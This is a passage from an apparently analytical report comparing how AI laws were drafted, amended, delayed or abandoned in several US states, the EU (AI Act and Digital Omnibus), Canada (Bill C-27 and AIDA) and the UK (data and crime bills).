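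A short, specific delay can do less harm. The Illinois audits start a year later than the bill first proposed, but the requirement is already in the statute, and auditors have time to prepare. Opponents could still use that year to seek a repeal or another postponement.

California and New York differ in how much an agency can do without a new bill. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review each year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology. It must consider international and federal thresholds and consult academics, industry and open-source developers. It must also prefer definitions that a company can apply before it starts training and that outsiders can check. The department sends its recommendations to the legislature, which does not have to adopt them.

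In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the law for lacking "updateability". The criticism is fair for the computing threshold. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and that new legislation may then be necessary. A new bill would give every interested company a chance to seek changes to the rest of the law. The defense of California's approach is that deciding whom to regulate is a political choice, and that companies can plan around a number that officials cannot change on their own.

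The amended RAISE Act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and lets the department write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, treats this as one of the act's main departures from California's law. Governor Hochul had demanded the rewrite on the grounds that the bill should be more specific, so it is surprising that the rewrite kept rulemaking power. One explanation is that the office belongs to her own administration, so she gave up little by agreeing to it. The rules may eventually matter more than the provisions that legislators lost, but a later governor could use the same power to ask very little of developers.

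New York's legislature has also returned to both of the rules it passed through the budget, this time with standalone bills. In 2026 it passed a bill that would require operators of companion chatbots to check users' ages and keep minors away from features that simulate emotional relationships. It also passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban the use of personal data to set prices, with exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty programs (MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026)). The pricing bill directly amends the disclosure rule from the 2025 budget.

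The two modest rules from the budget were therefore followed by stricter ones, while the more ambitious RAISE Act and Colorado's SB 24-205 lost much of their content before they took effect. The difference probably has less to do with the type of bill than with what each law requires. A pricing notice costs a retailer little, and once it is in force, legislators can cite what it reveals when they argue for a ban. A broad duty of care gives opponents a strong reason to fight it before it takes effect. California reached a similar result after the veto of SB 1047, when legislators passed a narrower law that has survived.

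The governor still had to act on the stricter New York bills. Clark Hill expected that Hochul, if re-elected, would probably negotiate changes before signing them, as she did with the RAISE Act. The pricing ban and age checks that companies must follow may therefore differ considerably from those legislators passed.

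## The EU AI Act and the omnibus that amended it

Like Colorado, the European Union passed a broad standalone AI law in 2024 and postponed its main duties before they took effect, but it kept most of the law, which Colorado did not. A single amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start dates back by 12 to 16 months and added a new prohibition. It entered into force on July 27, 2026.

### One regulation for every sector

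The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It had considered writing separate AI rules for each sector, but chose one law for all of them. The final text, Regulation 2024/1689, combines three kinds of rules:

- Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as some kinds of social scoring.
- The longest part covers high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I). Others are for sensitive uses such as hiring, education or border control (Annex III). Their providers must manage risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and have each system assessed before selling it.
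- Developers of general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The Commission's proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added one during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days before the Council settled its position in December 2022. The bill covered AI in general, which made this addition easier, because a set of sector laws would have had no obvious place for rules on a model without a particular use.

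### What member states may still regulate

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies in all 27 member states directly, whereas a directive sets goals that each country must write into its own law. The Act's stated purpose is to create a uniform legal framework for the single market (Council of the European Union, 2024). According to the first recital, an introductory paragraph reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorizes them to.

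A recital guides interpretation but creates no rule by itself. The limit on member states comes from the principle that EU law overrides conflicting national law, and courts will have to settle how much countries may add to the Act. The Act clearly lets countries pass laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI, and restrict remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, more tightly than it does. It does not cover military or national security uses.

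National lawmakers can also still legislate on subjects that the Act does not regulate, including most criminal law. In 2025, for example, Italy's parliament passed an AI law that made harmful deepfakes a crime. But a national licensing scheme for high-risk systems would almost certainly conflict with the Act.

American opponents of preemption objected to blocking state laws without replacing them. The EU AI Act answers that objection in principle, because the same regulation limits national laws and sets EU-wide duties. The postponement weakens that answer for a while. A country that wanted its own rules on AI credit scoring in 2027 would risk a legal challenge, even though the Act's rules on credit scoring will not yet apply. The gap is smaller than the one the 2025 moratorium would have created, because EU privacy, consumer and discrimination law applies in the meantime and the AI duties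 have a start date.

### The liability directive that never passed

The Commission handled compensation for harm separately. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the harm.

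The proposed AI Liability Directive depended on the AI Act for its definitions, so legislators waited for the Act to be finished. By then the political mood had turned toward cutting regulation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement, and it did so later that year.

Putting liability in a separate bill kept a dispute over civil law out of the AI Act, but it also left the liability rules in a bill that no one felt bound to pass. It is hard to know whether the rules would have survived inside the Act, since many governments guard their civil law closely and might have insisted on removing them. Some liability rules for AI did become law through the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software, including AI. Member states must apply the directive to products sold after December 9, 2026,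 but it does not help someone whom an AI system has unfairly rejected for a job.

### How the Commission can update the Act

The Act gives the Commission several ways to change details without a new law. The most important is the delegated act, a rule that the Commission may adopt within limits that legislators set in advance. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within three months of receiving it, and either can extend that deadline by three months. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. The power lasts five years and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

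The Commission can use delegated acts to change the list of high-risk uses, but *Article 7*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets it add uses only within the areas that Annex III already names. Annex III names eight areas, according to a 2026 Commission review that the Council of the European Union circulated. Adding a ninth area or a new ban would take a new law. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, points out that the Commission can update the annexes but not the list of prohibited practices.

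Whether the Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk depends mainly on the computing power used to train it. Under *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission must change the threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and has said that it could add further thresholds. It can also designate a model trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

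This is much more flexible than California's law or the FRONTIER Act, under which officials could not lower a threshold by themselves. The Commission had not changed the threshold from 10²⁵ by the time the omnibus took effect.

Article 112 of the Act also requires the European Commission to check the high-risk list and the bans every year, and to complete a broader evaluation by August 2, 2028 and every four years after that. The Commission reports its findings to Parliament and the Council, which need not act on them.

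### Why these powers did not solve the delay

The Act states the duties for high-risk systems in general terms, requiring, for example, an "appropriate" degree of accuracy and robustness. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, were supposed to supply the detail in technical standards drafted by experts from industry and national institutes. Once the EU formally recognizes a standard, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the Act.

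The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that deadline. The Commission then missed its own deadline of February 2, 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Many governments were also late in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Companies still faced a legal duty to comply from August 2, 2026.

The Commission could change the compute threshold by itself, but not the start dates, which legislators had fixed in Article 113. The Act lets it write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver, but it would have had fewer engineers to do the same technical work, and the specifications would probably also have reached companies too late. National authorities could have enforced the rules gently at first, but each country would have decided how lenient to be, and companies would still have been breaking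 the law.

The Act's drafters planned for changes in AI but included no procedure for delays in their own preparations, so changing a date required the same three institutions as passing the original Act.

### Why the Commission split the digital package

On November 19, 2025, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package with separate proposals for AI and for data. According to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*, the wider package would also amend the GDPR (the EU's general privacy law) and laws on electronic communications, cybersecurity and data sharing.

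The AI changes had to become law by August 2026, while the rest of the package had no such deadline. Any change to the GDPR provokes long disputes, which could have delayed the AI changes if everything had been in a single bill. When negotiators settled the AI part in May 2026, the rest of the package was still a proposal. Splitting the package kept the AI changes from being lost with a larger bill, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act was in December 2024.

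The omnibus that remained, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), amends three laws, on AI, civil aviation and machinery, but nearly all of it concerns the AI Act. In American terms, it is closer to a standalone amendment bill than to a year-end package.

The European Commission presented the proposal as part of its commitment to a clear and innovation-friendly AI Act. *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm CMS, attributes the proposal more fully to late standards and guidance and to worries that the Act was too complex and would hurt European competitiveness. The proposal included a delay to address the late standards and guidance, and changes in substance to address the worries about complexity and competitiveness.

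### The race to August 2, 2026

The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than a final deadline for each group of systems. Parliament and the Council made those deadlines the fixed start dates instead.

Fixed dates are easier to plan around, and they keep the Commission from postponing the rules by withholding its confirmation. But if the standards are late again, the EU will need another amendment. Companies have seen legislators move a deadline weeks before it arrived, and some may wait to see whether they do it again. Opponents of Colorado's law gained a similar advantage after its first delay.

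The Council of the European Union produced several drafts, including a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that was marked for limited circulation. Parliament adopted its amendments on March 26. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over products already covered by EU safety laws delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They agreed on May 7 after nine hours of talks at their third formal meeting, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*.

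The machinery industry gained most from that dispute. The omnibus exempts AI in machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to write similar ones under the machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, reports that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

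Parliament approved the deal on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The official text was published on July 24, "at the very last minute", according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. EU laws normally enter into force twenty days after publication, which would have been August 13. Legislators shortened the wait to three days, so the delay took effect on July 27, six days before the original duties would have begun.

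The deadline had made the omnibus something like a must-pass bill. Nearly everyone in the talks wanted to avoid reaching August 2 without standards, so anyone who could hold up the agreement had leverage to ask for something else.

### What a delay does permanently

The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027 in the sensitive areas of Annex III, sixteen months later than planned, and from August 2, 2028 in regulated products, a year later than planned.

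Part of the effect will outlast those dates, because the high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The omnibus clarifies that a company that lawfully sold one unit of a model before then can keep selling others of the same type without meeting the new requirements. A hiring system that goes on sale in the autumn of 2027 can therefore stay exempt as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption matters less for software that companies revise often, though they may argue over which revisions are significant.

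The delay also affects Article 7, which lets the Commission update the list of high-risk uses. Article 7 is among the provisions the omnibus postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the same later start dates for it. If that reading is right, the Commission cannot add a newly dangerous use to the list before December 2027, even if its yearly review finds one.

### Changes beyond the dates

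The omnibus makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act, several of them substantive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, nonetheless calls the result "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and the core requirements for those systems did survive.

One change moves power from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The office alone will supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities will still supervise some sectors and most organizations that only use such systems. Companies will deal with one regulator instead of up to 27, but enforcement will depend heavily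 on how many staff the Commission gives the office. Legislators asked for "adequate" resources without setting a budget.

Another change gives the Commission a delegated power that it can use only to loosen the AI Act's rules. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must identify cases in which product safety laws already protect people as well as the Act does, and it may then limit the Act's requirements for those products. The overall level of protection must not fall, but the Commission judges what counts as equivalent.

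The omnibus also lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. Previously, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems do this. The omnibus also extends the relief that small companies already had, including lower maximum fines, to somewhat larger ones.

Parliament and the Council changed parts of the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI and instead ask governments to encourage such training. The final text keeps a weaker duty on companies. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that fall in a high-risk area but that they exempt from the high-risk rules as harmless. The final text requires a shorter registration, so outsiders can still see which companies have used the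 exemption. These changes suggest that the short procedure still left time for real bargaining.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The Commission's proposal did not mention sexual deepfakes. Within weeks, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children, and the scandal led Parliament and the Council to add a ban.

The omnibus bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if producing such images is the system's purpose, or if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes. A person or organization using a system breaks the rule only by using it for that purpose. The ban has applied since December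 2, 2026.

The EU ban applies to the tool itself, while the TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with published images. The ban complements a 2024 directive that requires member states to make sharing these images a crime.

Only a full law can extend the Act's list of bans, so without the omnibus, responding to the scandal would have required a new proposal from the Commission. The omnibus was already moving and had a deadline, and it turned a response to events of early 2026 into law by July. However, the ban had no impact assessment, and the Commission had gathered its evidence from the public before the scandal. The drafters made up for this to some degree with unusually detailed recitals, which exclude cartoonish images and medical uses and list possible safeguards, such as filtering training data and refusing certain requests. Companies that release open models face the most uncertainty, since other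 people can remove a model's safeguards after its release. The recitals say only that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the company released the model.

### Criticism of the omnibus method

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment for the AI omnibus. It published a staff working document instead, arguing that the changes were targeted, technical adjustments to rules legislators had already agreed. Its call for evidence ran for four weeks in September and October 2025 and covered the whole digital package.

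Six days after the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, published findings on how the Commission had prepared three earlier sets of urgent proposals. These concerned corporate sustainability duties (the Commission's first omnibus), migrant smuggling and farm policy. She did not examine the AI omnibus. She found that the Commission had interpreted "urgency" broadly, had not justified it well enough to the public and had kept poor records, and that together these shortcomings amounted to maladministration.

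The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) found that the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft sustainability omnibus, although even the fast-track procedure allows 48 hours. It also found that the Commission had failed to consult a broad and balanced range of people on the sustainability and farm proposals.

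The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had objective reasons to act urgently in all three cases. According to the European Ombudsman, it had earlier argued that its Better Regulation rules, which call for impact assessments and consultation, are not legally binding. But it agreed to record and explain exceptions, and to publish the evidence for urgent proposals within three months. In April it listed the factors that could justify urgency, including crises, legal deadlines and a "political context" that creates a need to act.

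Anjinho closed the cases on June 23, a week after Parliament had approved the AI omnibus, and said she would monitor what the Commission did. She thought the term "political context" was too vague because it might let the Commission treat any political priority as urgent. She also pointed out that evidence published three months after a proposal may come too late when legislators finish within a few months. Quentin Mautray, a lawyer at the environmental law group ClientEarth, said the Commission "cannot use political whims as a shortcut around evidence".

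The AI omnibus is easier to defend than the sustainability one. August 2, 2026 was a legal deadline, one of the Commission's most concrete grounds for urgency, and the Commission published the staff working document with the proposal. But it created some of the urgency itself by waiting until November 2025 to propose a delay, even though it knew by spring that the standards would be late. An earlier proposal would have left time for a proper consultation.

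### Comparing the scrutiny of the two laws

Before proposing the original Act, the Commission published a white paper in February 2020, received more than 1,200 responses and wrote a full impact assessment. European Sources Online gives the main dates in the Act's later passage, and the final text and European Parliament (2026) give those of the omnibus.

| Stage | AI Act | Digital Omnibus on AI |
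|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 21, 2021 | November 19, 2025 |
| Parliament's negotiating position | June 14, 2023 | March 26, 2026 |
| Political agreement | December 9, 2023 | May 7, 2026 |
| Parliament's approval | March 13, 2024 | June 16, 2026 |
| Council's approval | May 21, 2024 | June 29, 2026 |
| Entry into force | August 1, 2024 | July 27, 2026 |
| Time from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 8 months |

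The omnibus went through the same formal stages as the Act in about a fifth of the time, and advisory bodies had trouble keeping up. The EU's data protection authorities gave their opinion in January, early enough to inform the negotiations, but the Committee of the Regions, which represents local and regional governments, adopted its opinion on May 7, the day the negotiators reached their deal.

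The totals are a poor guide to how closely anyone examined a particular provision. The chapter on general-purpose models was not in the 2021 proposal, so the impact assessment did not cover it. Negotiators settled the chapter's 10²⁵ threshold in private during the last weeks of 2023. The threshold received less public scrutiny than the new start dates for high-risk systems, which were in the Commission's omnibus proposal and were debated for months by industry and civil society groups.

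The speed is harder to justify for the omnibus's other provisions. The EU did not need to settle the AI Office's inspection powers, the use of sensitive data or the treatment of machinery by August 2. A short law that only moved the dates would have been enough. When the EU revised its sustainability rules in 2025, it approved a "stop-the-clock" directive within seven weeks to postpone the deadlines and negotiated the substantive changes separately. Doing the same for AI would have left time for an impact assessment of the other provisions, although the machinery industry would have lost its leverage and the ban on nudification apps might have had to wait.

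## Canada's AI act inside a privacy bill

Unlike the EU, which had an AI law to postpone, Canada never passed one. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as one part of a privacy bill, C-27, and the whole bill died in January 2025 before it could pass. The dispute that finally stopped it was about privacy enforcement, though the many critics who blame the bundling are partly right.

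### Three acts in one bill

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, introduced C-27 on June 16, 2022. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a Library of Parliament briefing, describes the three acts the bill would have created. Part 1 would have replaced Canada's privacy rules for companies, which dated from 2000. Part 2 would have set up a tribunal above the Privacy Commissioner, who could only recommend penalties to it. Both parts came largely from an earlier bill, C-11, which died in August 2021 when the prime minister called an election. Part 3, the AI act, was new.

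AIDA would have covered companies that developed, supplied or ran AI systems in trade between provinces or countries, but not federal government institutions. A company responsible for a "high-impact" system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, publish a plain-language description of the system, and tell the minister if its use was likely to cause material harm. The minister could have ordered an audit at the company's expense, or ordered the company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

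Companies that broke these rules faced fines of up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever was greater. The act also created crimes, such as recklessly releasing a system that caused serious injury. These carried fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, and individuals could go to prison for just under five years.

### What the government would decide later

The bill defined a high-impact system as one that met criteria the cabinet would write after the act passed. Elizabeth May of the Green Party called this a tautology and asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" (speech on openparliament.ca, a site that republishes parliamentary debates). Regulations would also have settled what counted as material harm, who was qualified to audit a company, and how administrative penalties worked. The cabinet would have chosen the date on which the act took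 effect.

Most of the duties applied only to high-impact systems, and the criteria for those were left to cabinet, so members were asked to approve a regulator's powers without knowing whom it would regulate. The Government of Canada's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)* presented the act as a first step toward a regulatory system. Leaving the criteria to cabinet has some merit in a field that changes quickly, since cabinet can revise them without taking a new bill through three readings in each chamber. But the EU's Act names its high-risk areas in the law itself, so legislators could debate them.

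The minister would also have held most of the enforcement powers. He could have appointed an AI and Data Commissioner, but only as an official of his department, which promotes the AI industry. Conservative MP Rick Perkins objected that one minister would define the rules, decide who had broken them and impose the fines.

### One debate and two votes

On November 22, 2022, the New Democratic Party (NDP), a left-wing opposition party, asked the Speaker to use his power to split votes on unrelated matters so that members could vote on AIDA separately. The Conservatives agreed and pointed out that AIDA referred to the new privacy act only once, to borrow its definition of personal information.

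The government replied that privacy linked all three parts. It argued that existing privacy law did not protect people adequately from AI, so members had to consider the risks together. Since companies train AI systems on personal data, this is a reasonable case for writing the two sets of rules at the same time, but a weaker one for putting them in one bill. The bill has only a single cross-reference between them, and one would expect more if the rules had to fit together so closely.

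In his ruling of November 28, the Speaker accepted that a broad theme connected the parts but found no clear link beyond it (openparliament.ca, 2022). He ordered one vote on the two privacy parts and another on AIDA. The bill itself remained undivided, with a single debate and a single committee to study everything that passed.

The separate vote that the NDP had won gave the House a chance to drop the AI act and keep the rest. On April 24, 2023, members approved the privacy parts by 205 to 109 and AIDA by 203 to 112, according to the Parliament of Canada's *C-27* page. The Conservatives voted against the privacy parts, while the NDP and the Bloc Québécois joined the governing Liberals in support. The AIDA count was so similar that most NDP and Bloc members must have supported it too.

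### The minister's amendments

OpenAI released ChatGPT two days after the Speaker's ruling, and the AI act had nothing specific on such systems. When the industry committee opened its hearings on September 26, 2023, Champagne said the government would consider changes to both the privacy act and the AI act, but he did not bring the wording. Two days later, opposition members stopped the hearing just after the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, finished his opening remarks, and passed a motion demanding the text, as Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023) reported. Conservative Brad Vis called it an insult to ask witnesses to testify on a bill that was about to change.

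The committee received an outline in early October but agreed to wait for the AI text until its hearings turned to AIDA. That text arrived on November 28, after ten meetings. In the package, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), Champagne proposed to list seven classes of high-impact use in a schedule to the act:

- employment decisions
- decisions on whether and how to provide services to someone
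- identifying people, or judging their behavior or state of mind, from biometric data
- moderating and ranking content online
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

The cabinet could have added, changed or deleted classes by regulation, after weighing criteria that included effects on human rights. That is a broader power than the European Commission has over the EU's list. Several classes involved institutions that provinces largely run, such as hospitals and courts. AIDA would not have regulated those institutions directly, but would have covered companies that sold them AI across provincial borders.

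The amendments added duties for general-purpose systems. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess foreseeable harms, test its safeguards, have a third party check its compliance and make its best efforts to ensure people could identify the system's output as AI-generated. The commissioner would have gained powers to investigate and audit, though the office would have stayed inside the department.

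These changes answered much of the criticism, including May's. They also made AIDA a substantially different act, which the House had not debated at second reading, and many details still depended on regulations. Ryan Williams, a Conservative on the committee, told the House on November 30 that six of seven witnesses had rated AIDA one out of ten. They were rating the original text, because he had asked them about three weeks earlier, before the new wording existed.

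### The missing consultation

Critics also complained that the government had not consulted the public before introducing the AI act. By contrast, the privacy parts followed consultations on digital policy that began in June 2018, a departmental discussion paper on privacy reform, and an earlier version of the text that had gone before Parliament as C-11.

In April 2024, more than 20 organizations, from Amnesty International's Canadian section to the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a right-leaning think tank, asked Champagne to take AIDA back for public consultation and redrafting. The NDP's Brian Masse read out their names in a debate recorded in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386* (2024).

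The government gave the committee a list of more than 300 meetings it had held on C-27, according to a written question reproduced on openparliament.ca (2024). But Champagne wrote to the committee that the feedback on AIDA had come in since June 2022, when the bill was introduced. The meetings therefore probably did more to revise the AI act than to shape its original draft, and groups that were not invited had no equivalent access to the government.

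### A year in committee

| Stage | Dates | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction to second-reading votes | June 16, 2022 to April 24, 2023 | 10 months, 6 sittings |
| Waiting for committee study | April 24 to September 26, 2023 | 5 months |
| Committee study before clause-by-clause | September 26, 2023 to April 8, 2024 | 6 months, 21 meetings |
| Clause-by-clause study | April 8 to September 26, 2024 | Almost 6 months, 13 meetings |
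| No further meetings on the bill | September 26, 2024 to January 6, 2025 | 3 months |

By Masse's count, the committee had more than 200 amendments to consider. Clause 2 of the bill contained the entire privacy act, with its 130 sections, and AIDA was clause 39 of 40. According to openparliament.ca, the committee was still on clause 2 on September 19, 2024, so it never reached AIDA.

The tribunal was the obstacle because Masse and other opposition members thought it would let political appointees overrule the Privacy Commissioner. By late September a member described the committee as "at an impasse on the tribunal" and recalled a proposal to pause the study while the parties negotiated. Masse accused the Liberals of using up the committee's time on their own bill because they had no answer, and said that further amendments Champagne had promised never came. Liberal members disputed the word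 "filibuster" and blamed the opposition for much of the delay.

### Three attempts to divide the bill

Opposition members tried to separate the bill's two halves. In June 2023, before the hearings began, the Conservatives moved to split the bill in three. Perkins called it a "mini-omnibus bill" and said the government would pass more if it introduced its proposals separately. Kevin Lamoureux, speaking for the government, found this comical. He said the Conservatives held up everything, so extra bills would only give them more to hold up. Both speeches are in openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214*.

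Williams tried again on November 30, 2023, with a motion that would have let the committee make AIDA a separate bill. The government moved that the House go on to other business and won by 171 to 145, according to the House of Commons' *Journals No. 259* (2023). The Bloc sided with the Conservatives, but most of the NDP voted with the government, which would have lost if those members had voted the other way.

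A year later Masse himself proposed splitting the bill along the same lines, hoping to rescue the privacy half. The House of Commons' *Journals No. 386* (2024) record a debate on December 10 but no vote. Lamoureux answered that dividing the bill "could ultimately prevent one aspect from being able to pass". Less than four weeks later, on January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and killed the whole bill. The House could have revived it in a new session, but an election that spring removed that possibility.

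### Did bundling sink both halves?

Masse argued that the government should never have started on AI before finishing privacy reform. The timetable partly supports him. The committee held 21 meetings before it began voting on clauses, and it spent part of that time on AIDA and the argument over its missing amendments. If the bill had covered only privacy, members would probably have reached the dispute over the tribunal months earlier and had more time to settle it.

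Without AIDA, the committee would still have had to settle the dispute over the tribunal, which was in the privacy half of the bill. The Liberals had a minority of seats and needed at least one other party's votes in committee, and dropping AIDA would not have won those votes. An earlier bill, C-11, contained much the same privacy text without an AI act, and it also failed when an election was called nine months after its introduction.

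Even a quick agreement in September 2024 might have come too late for C-27, which still had to pass two more stages in the House and then the Senate. That autumn the Conservatives blocked most House business over the government's refusal to release unredacted documents about a green technology fund.

The bundling probably hurt AIDA more than it hurt the privacy act. Because AIDA came at the back of the bill, a dispute unrelated to AI held it up, and the committee never voted on amendments that might have made it acceptable. AIDA might still have failed as a separate bill, since it would have needed its own committee study, with the same parties and the same complaints about consultation.

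C-27 also had no deadline like those for American spending bills and the EU's AI omnibus, so each dispute could drag on.

### The 2026 privacy bill

Some of the government's AI plans did not need the bill, including the Canadian AI safety institute that Champagne launched in late 2024. The next government gave AI its own minister, Evan Solomon, who introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, on June 15, 2026. It was the Liberals' third attempt at privacy reform (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*).

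C-36 would enact a privacy law without a successor to AIDA. According to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026), the bill recognizes privacy as a fundamental right, which the Conservatives had wanted in C-27. Its maximum fine, C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue, is the same one C-27 proposed for the worst privacy offenses.

Privacy and AI policy still overlap in C-36. Telecompaper's *Canada plans new legislation to update privacy law for digital economy* describes the bill as a key part of the government's national AI strategy, and the bill gives people rights over automated decisions. It also deals with surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set individual prices. These provisions resemble Part 1 of C-27, which already included a right to an explanation of automated decisions. C-36 leaves out C-27's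 duty on companies to assess and reduce the risks of their AI systems, including general-purpose ones.

Enforcement may cause trouble again. The government plans a digital regulator to oversee online safety and privacy, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* (2026). The independent Privacy Commissioner would not enforce the new law, a change that goes further than the tribunal opposition members resisted in 2024. The plan would also tie privacy to another contested subject, online safety, this time through a shared regulator.

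Even if C-36 passes, it will likely take years to come into effect. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada's new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026) quotes Solomon as wanting to be "super careful" with those rules. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that the law professor Michael Geist expects the whole act to take effect only around 2030, a decade after the Liberals introduced C-11.

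## AI clauses in British data and crime bills

The United Kingdom, like Canada, has no general AI act. Parliament has put AI rules in bills on other subjects, mainly the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, proposed several of these rules, and ministers sometimes responded by writing their own versions.

### What a British bill may carry

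An amendment must fall within a bill's scope, roughly the subjects its clauses already cover. In the House of Commons, the chair decides whether it does on the advice of the clerks, who are permanent officials, and then selects which admissible amendments members will debate. The government can also use its majority to cut the debate short.

In the Lords, an amendment must be relevant to the bill's subject matter. The clerks advise on relevance, but if a peer ignores their advice, only the House itself can refuse the amendment. Nobody selects amendments for debate and no timetable ends the debate, so a peer who finds a relevant bill can usually force a vote. No party has a majority, so the peer may well win it.

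Under these rules, broad bills are open to amendments on more subjects. The data bill covered digital identity checks, a map of underground pipes and cables, health records and police data. The crime bill covered subjects as varied as shoplifting, protests and child abuse, and ministers kept adding to it. A government that wants to keep unwelcome subjects out of a bill has to draft it narrowly from the start.

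### Copyright in the data bill

Developers train AI models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. They seldom say which works they used, so copyright owners have trouble charging for the use or suing over it. In December 2024 the government began a consultation on the problem. Its preferred option would have let developers use works unless the owners opted out.

The data bill was already in the Lords and did not address AI training. Baroness Kidron, a film director who belongs to no party, proposed clauses that would have made developers follow British copyright law and disclose what they had collected. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, would have enforced these duties too. On January 28, 2025, peers voted 145 to 126 for an amendment requiring the Commissioner to report on how well that enforcement worked. The Commons, where Labour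 had a large majority, later removed the clauses.

Kidron then tried several new versions during ping-pong, the process in which the two houses send a bill back and forth until they agree on one text.

| Lords vote, 2025 | What peers asked for | Commons response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12, 272 to 125 | Regulations on disclosing "business data" used in AI models | Rejected May 14 |
| May 19, 289 to 118 | Regulations on disclosing copyrighted works | Rejected May 22, 195 to 124 |
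| June 2, 242 to 116 | A ministerial statement and a draft bill | Rejected June 3, 317 to 185 |
| June 4, 221 to 116 | The same text again | Rejected June 10, with an alternative |

The first version, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), applies to a "trader" and its "business data". Those terms come from the part of the bill on sharing data between companies, and using them probably made the amendment easier to defend as relevant to the bill.

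The Commons rejected the May 19 version because it "would involve charges on public funds" and gave no other reason (UK Parliament). The Commons claims the final say on public money, and by convention peers do not send back the same proposal after an objection on those grounds. Kidron's next version dropped the duty on developers and asked only for a statement on the scale of copyright infringement, within three months of a government report, and for a draft bill. When that version reached the Commons for the last time, the Speaker confirmed that it raised no question of public money (Westminster Brief). Like the Byrd rule in the US Senate, the objection changed the content of the proposal as well as its chances of passing.

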